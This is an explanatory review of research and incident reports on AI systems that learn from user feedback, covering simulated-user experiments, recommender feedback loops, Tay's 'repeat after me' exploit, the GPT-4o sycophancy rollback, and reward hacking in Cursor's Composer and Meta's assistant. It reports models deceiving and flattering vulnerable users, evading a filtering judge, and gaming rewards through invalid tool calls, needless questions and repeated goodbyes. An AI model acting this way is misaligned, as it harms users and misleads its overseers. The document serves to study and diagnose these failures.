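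### When the model cannot tell users apart

Targeting requires something that identifies the vulnerable users. Suppose that encouragement gains *a* points of reward with a vulnerable user and loses *b* points with anyone else, and that a share *p* of users is vulnerable. If the model can tell who is who, encouraging the vulnerable users pays however small *p* is. If it can't, encouragement pays only when

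*pa* > (1 − *p*)*b*.

At *p* = 2%, the gain would have to be 49 times the loss. Williams and colleagues tested an intermediate case, in which both groups opened with identical messages and only the later conversation could distinguish them. The model behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with other users. Because it identified vulnerable users imperfectly, it also behaved harmfully toward some people who had never rewarded it for doing so.

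In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied users whose wishes are mostly hidden. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as an emotional-support chatbot and varied only the share of simulated users who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested it on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged half of the posters to be at fault.

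The original model endorsed 34% of the at-fault posters, meaning it told them they were not in the wrong and named no fault of theirs. This rate rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10 percentage points of validation-seekers in the training population. It stayed between 34% and 36% when there were no validation-seekers in training.

Such a rise could mean that the model had become worse at recognizing fault, or that it recognized fault as well as before and endorsed people more readily. Let *H* be the endorsement rate for posters not at fault, *F* the rate for those at fault, and *z* the function that converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve. Signal-detection theory then defines

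*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

Discrimination, *d′*, measures how well the model's endorsements separate posters not at fault from those at fault, and the criterion, *c*, measures how reluctant the model is to endorse anyone. Raising the share of validation-seekers by 50 percentage points lowered *c* by 0.46 or 0.69, depending on which language model judged the replies, and didn't lower *d′*. The original model endorsed 61% of posters not at fault and 34% of those at fault. If *c* fell by 0.46 and *d′* stayed the same, those rates would rise to about 77% and 52%.

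Explicitly asking the model to tell them if they were wrong gave posters almost no protection, as their endorsement rate rose by 11 points, compared with 13 for those who didn't ask. When Zhang and colleagues instead stated each user's goal during training, the model learned to target users who wanted validation, endorsing at least 96% of them whether or not they were at fault. Removing personal information from the training data would therefore be a poor safeguard by itself, since it may replace severe harm to a few people with milder harm to everyone. The milder harm can at least be detected in an average, but only if the test separates people who are at fault from people who are not. Standard tests of sycophancy and emotional skill don't do this, and their scores hardly changed.

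### Safety training and filtering

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, the first of which was to mix standard safety-training examples into every round. Even when these made up as much as 75% of the data, harmful behavior in therapy-talk hardly fell. But the models' scores on the public benchmarks improved, so a developer relying on them would have concluded that the remedy was working.

The second remedy was to filter the conversations with another language model, GPT-4o-mini, which removed those it classified as harmful before they could become training data. The researchers tried four versions: a plain instruction, a written set of principles, a five-point scale with a strict cutoff, and one that used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was best in every setting.

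In the booking-assistance environment, the filter mostly stopped false confirmations, but the model learned to discourage users from booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge didn't catch this, even though it had been told that users couldn't see the errors and that hiding them was deception. A user might never have suspected the advice about the weather, though they would soon have discovered that a booking didn't exist.

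Filtering also failed to stop harmful behavior in therapy-talk and political questions, where the judge recognized most of the bad conversations. This is probably because a filter removes conversations past a threshold, but those just within it still get the highest ratings. The model trained only on borderline cases that the judge had passed, and its behavior still moved past the threshold. Zhang and colleagues also tried penalties on endorsement, which worked no better and had effects that varied between training runs.

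### Other models and other training methods

Williams and colleagues found substantial increases in harmful behavior in Google's Gemma-2 models as well as in Llama, including in the largest Gemma-2 model, which has 27 billion weights. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted three of the four settings and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights. Half of the simulated users were vulnerable, and the main measure was how much more harmful a model's answers were to them than to the other users.

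Larger models exploited vulnerable users less in therapy-talk (the rank correlation with size was −0.84) but more in action-advice and political questions (+0.81 and +0.72). To find out why, the researchers changed action-advice step by step until it resembled therapy-talk. Presenting the chatbot as a therapist alone removed the positive correlation. The correlation approached the therapy-talk result only when the notes also stated who was vulnerable and users' writing style no longer revealed this. Larger models apparently respond better to an explicit warning and are also better at detecting and exploiting a subtle cue.

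Most of the seven safety benchmarks that Eshuijs and colleagues examined did not predict which models training would make exploitative. A sycophancy benchmark was a strong predictor in action-advice but not in therapy-talk. The models' answers before training were no more informative. Qwen1.5-Chat with 4 billion parameters showed no targeted harm during the first half of its therapy training, but later showed more than the two smallest models in its family. A developer who examined only an early checkpoint would have missed the later harm.

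The training method may also matter. Eshuijs and colleagues used GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt, and they compared five at a time. Williams and colleagues used KTO and picked out the extremes among 160 conversations. A harmful answer with a probability of 1% appears in about 5% of groups of five but in 80% of batches of 160. Eshuijs and colleagues argue that GRPO therefore leaves more of the original safety training intact. In support, they found that two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training became about as exploitative in therapy-talk as the smallest chat models, while 7-billion-parameter chat models showed little or no exploitation.

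Audiences that compare competing messages can also reward dishonesty. El and Zou (2025, *Moloch's Bargain*) had Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Twenty simulated people chose between two versions of each, and El and Zou trained the models on the winners. After one variant of this training, Qwen's posts beat the untrained model's in 57.5% of comparisons, and the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama's posts also became more popular, but the share containing disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

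The sales result is weaker than it first appears, because the 6.3% gain in sales and the 14% rise in deceptive marketing that the paper's abstract links come from two different training variants. The 14% is also a relative increase, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%. El and Zou trained each model only once on its audience's choices, so their results don't show whether further rounds would have made the pitches more deceptive.

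### How the training algorithm can reveal an incentive

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in deliberately tiny tests that two developers can use the same reward signal and still end up with different behavior. "Auto-induced distributional shift" is their term for feedback-induced shift. They call an incentive hidden if changing the data would improve the learner's score but the learner behaves as though the incentive were absent.

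In one test, a learner repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on both its current choice and its previous one.

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperate | ½ | 0 |

Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating at the current step but lowers the next step's reward by one point. Constant defection therefore earns −½ per step, and constant cooperation earns 0. Cooperating represents influencing one's own future data. The researchers set the learner to count only its immediate reward, so it should defect, and it did when trained with an ordinary algorithm.

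They then added population-based training, which trains several learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. In large populations, the learners often cooperated, although the reward was unchanged and each learner still counted only the present step. Selection after several steps favors learners whose earlier choices improved their later position, but cooperation emerged even with selection after every step. A learner that cooperates now has probably just cooperated, so it tends to earn 0, while a habitual defector earns −½. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, can be misled by the same correlation, and it kept cooperating in 3 of 5 runs without any selection between learners.

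The second test was a prediction task in which a wrong forecast made later outcomes easier to predict. Models did not learn to exploit this under ordinary training, but they often did under population-based training.

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender in which displaying an article increases a reader's interest in its topic, and readers who dislike the top article visit less often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests more and the mix of readers faster. In most runs, a single type of reader came to dominate. The additional shift appeared only in recommenders with more than 60% accuracy. Among less accurate ones, population-based training caused less shift than ordinary training at the same accuracy.

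Their proposed remedy, context swapping, moves learners between copies of the environment so that each learner's influence on a copy benefits the next learner placed there. It greatly reduced the problem in both small tests but didn't work well in the recommender.

Companies may add a similar selection step unintentionally. Suppose a company trains several versions of a system on immediate ratings, runs them in a long A/B test and keeps the one with the best results. If each user stays with the same version throughout, a version that makes its users easier to please will get better results because of it. Randomly reassigning users during the test would resemble context swapping, and it is just as uncertain whether this would work outside small examples.

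### Recommenders that narrow choices or change tastes

A feedback loop can leave people worse off even if their tastes never change. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017), Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt simulated communities of 100 users with fixed preferences. In each round, ten new items arrived and every user chose one item, influenced by their preferences and the order of the recommendations. The researchers trained each recommender either once, after 50 rounds, or in every round from the tenth onwards, and ran each simulation with ten random seeds.

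They measured similarity of behavior as the number of items that two users had both chosen, divided by the number that at least one of them had chosen. If two people have each chosen 50 items and share 25 of them, their similarity is 25/75, or one third. The benchmark was an ideal recommender that knew everyone's true preferences. When a recommender was trained only once, similar users behaved slightly more alike than under the ideal one, and the difference then faded. With repeated training, the difference kept growing, and users got no corresponding benefit from the items they chose. Only a recommender that ranked items at random avoided this.

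The losses were unequal, and the users who benefited least from their choices tended to be those whose behavior had become most like their neighbors'. Chaney and colleagues therefore advise developers to examine the distribution of outcomes across users as well as the average. They also warn that a held-out test using logs from an earlier recommender favors new recommenders that resemble it.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated users whose preferences do change. They compared each recommender with one that shows random items, which serves as an approximation of having no recommender, much as a holdout group would. If *xₜ* describes the item a person chooses at time *t*, *uₜ* their preferences under the recommender and *vₜ* the preferences they would have had with random items, the measure of unwanted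 influence is

*D* = Σₜ E[*xₜ* · *uₜ* − *xₜ* · *vₜ*].

The product *x* · *u* measures how much someone with preferences *u* values the item. *D* is therefore large when people enjoy their choices mainly because the recommender has shaped their tastes.

A recommender trained for long-term engagement drove users' preferences towards a single point. One trained only for immediate engagement did the same to a lesser degree, so a short planning horizon reduces this influence without removing it. On an evaluation metric that accounts for such shifts, the long-term recommender scored 35% worse than the short-term one, which scored 40% worse than a recommender with a penalty for shifting preferences. Carroll and colleagues could also predict these shifts from records of earlier interactions almost as well as if they had known the true rules of preference change. A developer could make such a forecast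 before release, but would have to assume how preferences lead to clicks. The penalty also discourages every departure from the random baseline, including changes of taste that people would welcome.

### From a possible mechanism to a frequency

The 2% result shows that a model can learn to be dishonest with some users even when a large majority are sensible. It also shows that targeting depends on a reward for the harmful answer and a cue to which users will give that reward.

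The researchers chose these conditions, so the experiments don't show how often they occur among real users. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, the booking tool always fails, and harmful actions have an enjoyable outcome, an assumption they call unrealistic. Zhang and colleagues' result depends on a simulator that rewards validation. Eshuijs and colleagues compared their simulated ratings with those of a second language model and found low agreement. Carroll and colleagues stated in 2022 that nobody had measured how much recommenders manipulate preferences in practice.

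Some evidence comes from outside the simulations. El and Zou showed real people pairs of product descriptions, and in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%) people preferred the description written by the trained Llama model. So persuasiveness learned from simulated customers carried over to human ones, although the test didn't measure whether anyone was misled. Zhang and colleagues examined six usable emotional-support models that other developers had released. When posters who were at fault asked for honesty, five of the six endorsed them more often than the models they were built from did. However, the developers had trained these models on simulated users or automated scores, and the models differ from their originals in more than one way.

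Williams and colleagues add that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. A few well-known cases are not enough to estimate how often this happens, and those platforms also attracted people looking for companionship, who may already have been more vulnerable.

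## Reports on two failed releases: Tay and GPT-4o

Microsoft released its chatbot Tay in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 and began to withdraw it after four days. Both companies had tested their systems, and both published explanations of what their tests missed.

### Tay's first day

Tay was a Twitter chatbot meant to entertain 18- to 24-year-olds in the United States. On launch day, March 23, Fortune (2016) reported that Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it and would record conversations to tailor its speech to particular people.

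Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) says that the company had built in a lot of filtering, run user studies with diverse groups, and stress-tested Tay "specifically to make interacting with Tay a positive experience." Microsoft also already had a successful chatbot, XiaoIce, which some 40 million people were using in China. But it launched Tay partly to find out whether such a chatbot would appeal to people in a very different culture, so XiaoIce's record was weak evidence about how Americans on Twitter would treat Tay.

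Users soon discovered that if they wrote "repeat after me," Tay would post whatever they wrote next. Walker (2016) describes how people then competed to dictate the most offensive things they could think of. Microsoft said that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" had exploited a vulnerability, which it did not name. Tay signed off just after midnight, according to eWeek, having posted more than 96,000 tweets in about 16 hours. A week later, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during testing and soon had to withdraw it again.

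### How much Tay had learned

flyingpenguin's blog post *Repeat After Me* (2016) argues that hardly any learning was involved in Tay's offensive tweets, although many news reports said that users had taught it to be racist. Its author examined tens of thousands of tweets and found that users had dictated almost all the offensive ones word for word. The post also quotes Russell Thomas, a doctoral student in computational social science, who traced Tay's repeat function to a hand-written rule left over from ALICE or a similar open-source chatbot library. If they are right, a chatbot that never learned anything would have failed in the same way. The shift was in the users, who included people trying to make Tay misbehave.

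Dictation doesn't explain every case. flyingpenguin acknowledges an example from The Guardian in which Tay answered a question about whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist by bringing up Hitler. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* cites another, in which a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened and Tay replied that it was made up. These replies don't prove that Tay learned from its users, because the launch version, which Microsoft had built from anonymized public data and material by comedians, might have given the same answers.

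Asking the launch version and the final version the same questions would have settled this, but Microsoft's apology included no such comparison, and the company declined to tell NPR (2016) how the algorithm worked. Outsiders can't reliably calculate the share of dictated tweets, because Microsoft deleted some of the worst tweets and the blog includes only a small, non-random sample. Accounts of Tay's filters also differ. NPR reported that Tay apparently had no safeguard against repeating words such as "Hitler," while Thomas found rules meant to block trolling on certain topics, such as Gamergate, an online harassment campaign. Microsoft may have filtered only the topics it had anticipated.

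Tay's failure is good evidence that friendly test users are a poor substitute for hostile real users, but it is weak evidence about systems that learn after release.

### How OpenAI trained the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the following timeline:

- On Thursday, April 24, OpenAI began releasing the update, and it finished on Friday, April 25.
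- Late on Sunday, April 27, after two days of monitoring, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before every conversation. This reduced the flattery without changing the model's weights.
- On Monday, April 28, it began restoring an earlier checkpoint, which took about 24 hours.

The updated model flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

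The April update to GPT-4o was a batch update, not continuous learning. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each one, it tested many small changes to the training process separately, combined them in a single model and evaluated that model before release. It could therefore have tested the April checkpoint for as long as it wanted.

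OpenAI's training combines several reward signals, and the April update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. Other changes included fresher data and better use of memory. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A simple example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a user proposes a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight *w* and the primary signal has weight 1 − *w*, the totals are

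honest: 0.8 − 0.3*w*; flattering: 0.6 + 0.3*w*.

The flattering answer wins when *w* is above one third. If two changes each give approval an effective weight of 0.2, the honest answer still wins under either change alone. Together they raise the weight to 0.4, and the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. Testing each change alone would not have revealed this.

Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, suspects that OpenAI trained a separate model to predict users' ratings and that GPT-4o then learned to exploit its predictions. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was surprised that OpenAI had apparently never used the ratings this way before, since it had collected them for years. However, OpenAI's first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes such ratings as a normal part of how the company shapes its models. The change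 may have been that OpenAI gave the ratings their own reward signal.

### Offline tests, safety tests and expert testers

OpenAI used four kinds of checks before releasing an update like this one. In the first, offline evaluations, it ran the model on fixed datasets covering mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve releases specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation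 based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

Safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health. Sycophancy can harm someone with no bad intentions who asks about nothing obviously dangerous, such as a person seeking encouragement to quit a job. OpenAI tested for deception and hallucination (stating false information as fact), but it used those tests mainly to track progress.

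The tests also reflected an outdated picture of how people used ChatGPT. OpenAI writes that people were asking it for deeply personal advice much more often than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. This change in use is a covariate shift, and it made sycophancy more dangerous even before the model changed.

In the third check, expert testers spent time talking to the model, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks." Some felt that its behavior was slightly off. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But a member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had found the version, known internally as HH, too eager to prolong conversations and validate users. Three employees said that the team created a Slack channel to discuss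 the model's sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if that discussion took place outside the formal testing, but OpenAI's account makes the team's warning easier to overlook.

The fourth check was an A/B test with a small number of users, who liked the new version. OpenAI's leaders had to choose between this result and the testers' unease, and they released the update. Lambert finds the decision understandable, since models often feel odd and researchers are used to trusting what they can measure. To judge whether it was also reasonable, we would need a record of how often the testers had objected to versions that later turned out fine.

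### Why the A/B test favored the faulty version

OpenAI's A/B tests compare thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, users' choices between two answers shown side by side, and usage patterns. According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. Random assignment makes the comparison fair because the two groups differ only by chance. But the tests measure how much users approve of each version, so a fault that pleases users improves its results.

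Suppose that in 10% of conversations the user is about to make a mistake. The old version points out 80% of these mistakes, the new one points out 30%, and both otherwise agree with the user. Users approve of 40% of corrections and 80% of agreeable answers. In all other conversations, both versions get 70% approval. Overall approval is then

- old version: 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 67.8%;
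- new version: 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 69.8%.

The new version wins by 2 points, even though the share of mistakes it leaves uncorrected has risen from 20% to 70%. Testing more users would not help. With a million independent conversations for each version, the standard error of the difference would be less than 0.07 points, so the company would be almost certain that users preferred the worse version.

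OpenAI had also trained the new version partly on the same kind of clicks that it used in the test. If this had led to reward hacking, it would have looked like an improvement in the A/B test. Lambert quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who thinks that sycophancy probably arises when the person who writes a prompt also judges the answer. An A/B test on ChatGPT has the same weakness, because users rate answers to their own prompts, including answers that flatter them.

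Complaints began immediately after the full release. An average can rise while a minority strongly dislikes a change, and clicks don't measure how strongly people feel. Flattery may also become more annoying with repetition. OpenAI says it focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A longer test might have detected growing annoyance, but it could still have missed harm to people who kept enjoying the flattery. Lambert raises the possibility that the new model was better in most conversations and failed mainly in personal reflection and debate. In that case, the A/B average was correct but hid a serious problem in one kind of use.

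The solution is to keep the random assignment and measure something other than approval. For example, independent graders could look for sycophancy in a random sample of answers from each version.

### What OpenAI promised and what it did

OpenAI promised to let behavioral problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a release, even when the only evidence was indirect or qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, improve its offline and A/B tests, give expert testers more influence, and sometimes let volunteers try a version first. It said it would announce even small updates and list their known limitations.

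The sycophancy tests are the clearest evidence that OpenAI followed through. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) gives the latest GPT-4o model a sycophancy score of 0.145 and its replacement, gpt-5-main, a score of 0.052, where lower is better. OpenAI also measured sycophancy in random samples of answers from early A/B tests. It was 69% less common with gpt-5-main than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paid users. The offline score had fallen by 64%, so the two methods roughly agreed.

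However, OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when training GPT-5. If similar graders produced the reward and the test results, some of the measured improvement may come from training on those graders' criteria. The online results are only relative, so they don't show how often the new model was still sycophantic.

OpenAI later broadened its tests. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced new evaluation sets, including one for emotional reliance. *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports on long simulated conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance, but its safety section doesn't give a separate sycophancy score. The same is true of *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August card for the next default models. OpenAI may still run the sycophancy test internally, but outsiders can no longer compare scores from one default model to the next.

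It is harder to tell whether OpenAI kept its promise to block releases, because blocked versions usually leave no public trace. The GPT-5.6 card does describe one decision in which offline and online results differed. In deliberately difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages complied with policy, compared with 96.7% for the previous default model. The share of violations had therefore tripled, a statistically significant change. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses in its online experiments, released the model, and said it would investigate the disparity.

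That decision seems to conflict with the promise to block releases on indirect evidence even when A/B tests look good. But unlike in the GPT-4o decision, the online experiments tested for undesirable responses rather than approval, so they were capable of detecting the problem. Whether they would have detected a rare problem depends on how many relevant conversations OpenAI examined. OpenAI later developed a way to forecast a new model's behavior from logged conversations, another attempt to close the gap between offline and online results.

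OpenAI has kept its promise about announcements inconsistently. Its *Model Release Notes* list known limitations of a June 2025 voice update, including lower audio quality and occasional unintended sounds. But the entries for small changes to the style of its default models in February, March and May 2026 list none. According to the notes, OpenAI also withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini, in June 2025, less than a week after releasing it to users, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content after the release.

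Commercial pressure to maximize use also continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer GPT-5 wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to the announcement set a goal of increasing daily active users 5% by the end of the year. Daily return visits were among the measures that had favored HH.

### What the companies' accounts leave uncertain

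OpenAI described the version it restored in April 2025 as having "more balanced responses." Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version, called GG, was itself sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written publicly that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. The company did not want to go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback therefore reduced the sycophancy but did not end it. Someone who read only the post-mortem could easily conclude that the problem had lasted just a few days.

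The New York Times also identified almost 50 people who went through a mental health crisis while they were talking to ChatGPT. Three of them died, and nine ended up in the hospital. These cases can't be attributed to HH, which was in full use for only a few days, and they don't show how often ChatGPT caused the crisis.

The cause of the sycophancy is also less certain than the timeline. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says several changes may have contributed, while Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams at the company attributed the sycophancy to giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI could have tested whether the new reward signal contributed by retraining the model without it and comparing the two versions, but it reports no such experiment in its post-mortem. The explanation is plausible partly because Williams and colleagues produced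 similar behavior by training on simulated ratings.

Both companies also had an interest in how people understood their failures. Microsoft's emphasis on an attack drew attention away from a function that should not have been available. OpenAI's account is more detailed and more self-critical, and Willison compares it to a good report on a technical outage, but it doesn't mention that HH had increased daily return visits. Some people in the AI industry suspected that OpenAI had made the model sycophantic on purpose. Lambert rejects this and blames a training and evaluation error. He reports that people who train model behavior at several laboratories told him they weren't thinking about user retention. Their statements are compatible with the Times's account, since other people at OpenAI chose which version to release.

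Incident reports can show how a failure got past a company's checks, which simulations cannot. But OpenAI published a post-mortem on only one of its five major GPT-4o updates, and the lack of post-mortems on the other four doesn't mean they were sound, as GG shows. Companies usually investigate a release after people complain, and people rarely complain about a fault they enjoy. The first signs of trouble reached Altman in March, a month before HH, in emails from people who described incredible conversations with ChatGPT and felt that it understood them as no person ever had.

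## Measurements from products that learn from live use

Several companies have published measurements of products that were learning from their users without any public failure. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has described the fastest cycle among them. Its coding model, Composer, reads files, runs commands and edits a programmer's code. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explained in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how Cursor retrains the model on users' reactions and releases a new checkpoint as often as every five hours. (RL is reinforcement learning, which makes a model's actions more or less probable according to the reward they earn.)

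### Composer's five-hour cycle

Each cycle has five steps:

1. Cursor serves a checkpoint to users and collects billions of tokens from their interactions with it.
2. Software in the editor records how users respond, and Cursor converts those responses into a reward signal.
3. Cursor calculates how to adjust all the model's weights and updates them.
4. It runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to check that nothing has become significantly worse.
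5. If the results are good, it releases the new checkpoint and starts again.

Composer learns most of its skills in simulated coding environments before live training begins. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, said that live training can only improve a model that people already find worth using. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied computing infrastructure, described another limit. In a simulation, a model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, and training can compare the attempts. A real user's request produces only one attempt, and the user gets the result even if it is bad.

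Releasing so often keeps the data fully or almost fully on-policy. Suppose users complain that version 1 puts too many comments in their code, and version 2 writes fewer. If Cursor then trained version 3 on more complaints about version 1, version 3 would write even fewer comments, although version 2 had already fixed the problem. Jackson and colleagues warn that off-policy data make this overshoot more likely. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied a much simpler setting. They repeatedly deployed small models in two text-based puzzle games and trained them on lessons extracted from the models' play. They also found it critical that the lessons came from the same model that was being trained.

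A short cycle also limits what the reward signal can measure. Composer's users typically react to a suggested edit within an hour. But if a bug appears a week later, Cursor may already have released more than 30 newer checkpoints. Cassano expects to lengthen the cycle again as Composer takes on longer tasks.

### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Jackson and colleagues describe two cases of reward hacking. One involved the tool calls that Composer uses to read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Suppose that success has a reward of +1 and failure −1. Attempting a task with success probability *p* then has an expected reward of 2*p* − 1, while an invalid call yields 0, which is higher whenever *p* is below one half. Composer did learn to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor corrected this by counting invalid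 calls as negative examples.

In the other case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so training could not penalize it for code it didn't write. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to ask never reversed. The rate of editing would have fallen steeply without a correction, so Cursor changed the reward function to stabilize that rate.

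Jackson and colleagues say that monitoring caught the clarifying-question problem. They don't say how Cursor discovered the broken tool calls, how long either problem lasted or how many users received the affected checkpoints. They also don't say whether the tests before release gave any warning. Such tests can miss a decline spread over dozens of releases, because the change in each one can be too small to detect.

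### What Cursor's A/B results show

For Composer 1.5, Jackson and colleagues report that in A/B testing, edits that persist in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency, the delay before a response, fell by 10.3%. Persistent edits are a better measure than the approval clicks that favored OpenAI's faulty update, because a programmer who keeps an edit has to work with it afterwards. But the post doesn't include the number of users, the length of the tests, the starting rates, or margins of error.

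The clarifying-question hack could also have improved these numbers. Suppose 80 of 100 requests lead to routine edits, of which 90% persist, and 20 lead to risky edits, of which 40% persist. Overall, 80% of edits persist. If the model asks a question instead of making half of the risky edits, 76 of the remaining 90 edits persist, or 84.4%. That increase is more than twice the reported gain, but users receive four fewer edits worth keeping. Dissatisfied messages might also fall, because a user's answer to a question wouldn't count as a complaint.

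Cursor's gain may not have arisen this way. Jackson and colleagues don't say whether the rate is per edit or per request, or whether the tests took place before the correction. The share of requests that end in a persistent edit would settle the question, because it falls from 80% to 76% in this example.

### Real users and imperfect rewards

Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real users removes a mismatch between training and use. A company can simulate a programmer's computer quite accurately, but simulating the programmer is much harder, and any error in the simulation affects what the model learns.

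There is good evidence that simulations cause problems. Cassano said that a model can sometimes tell that it is in a fake environment and then tries tricks it wouldn't use in production. Cursor also reports that creating synthetic tasks at scale for a later model, Composer 2.5, led to unexpected reward hacking. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) presents closely matching training to the intended use as its main insight. Learning from real users removes the error that comes from simulating them.

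Learning from live use doesn't remove errors in the reward signal. Jackson and colleagues write that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it leads to a better model by definition. That is correct, but in both cases they describe, the reward failed to capture what users wanted. They also say that each attempted hack becomes a bug report, because real users are less forgiving than a benchmark, but this works only when somebody notices the hack. Any one clarifying question may look reasonable, and the problem becomes obvious only when someone counts the edits. A user may never notice a security flaw in code that otherwise works, so the edit persists and counts as a success.

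*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) shows how serious this can be when users cannot see the outcome. Small language models worked on tasks for simulated users by day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. In one setup, the judge was a separate model that read the user's request and reaction but not the result. In a customer-service test, the customers saw the conversation but not the database that showed whether the assistant had completed the task. The judge read their reactions correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which customers had thanked the assistant. Real customers with the same limited view could make the same mistake. Programmers can run the code they receive, so I expect the problem to be smaller for Cursor, but not absent.

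A five-hour cycle may also introduce a mismatch. If a batch comes mostly from programmers working in the European morning, a different mix of people will use the next checkpoint in the American afternoon. Jackson and colleagues don't discuss whether Cursor corrects for this.

### Hearts and engagement at Meta

Several years earlier, in August 2022, Meta released the chatbot BlenderBot 3 in the United States and collected users' ratings and comments as training data to improve later versions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to the Meta AI assistant, using the heart emoji that people can attach to a reply. Only about one reply in a thousand receives a heart.

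They trained a model to predict hearts and then trained three versions of the assistant, each with a different weight on this prediction alongside helpfulness and safety. In an A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts. The helpfulness changes below come from a separate offline test.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts per million replies | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
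|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

The version that received 28% more hearts also had the 16% drop in helpfulness, although Han and colleagues describe the result as up to 28% more hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety."

The goodbyes are a case of reward hacking. People often give a heart to the last message of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. But the goodbyes explain only a small part of the increase. If the extra 2.1% of replies containing "bye" earned hearts at twice the average rate, they would raise the total number of hearts by about 2%.

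Much of the rest probably came from a more cheerful tone, which Han and colleagues found by reading samples and using an automated classifier. It is unclear whether this made the assistant better. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship, and the model that predicted hearts was poor at telling factual replies from false ones.

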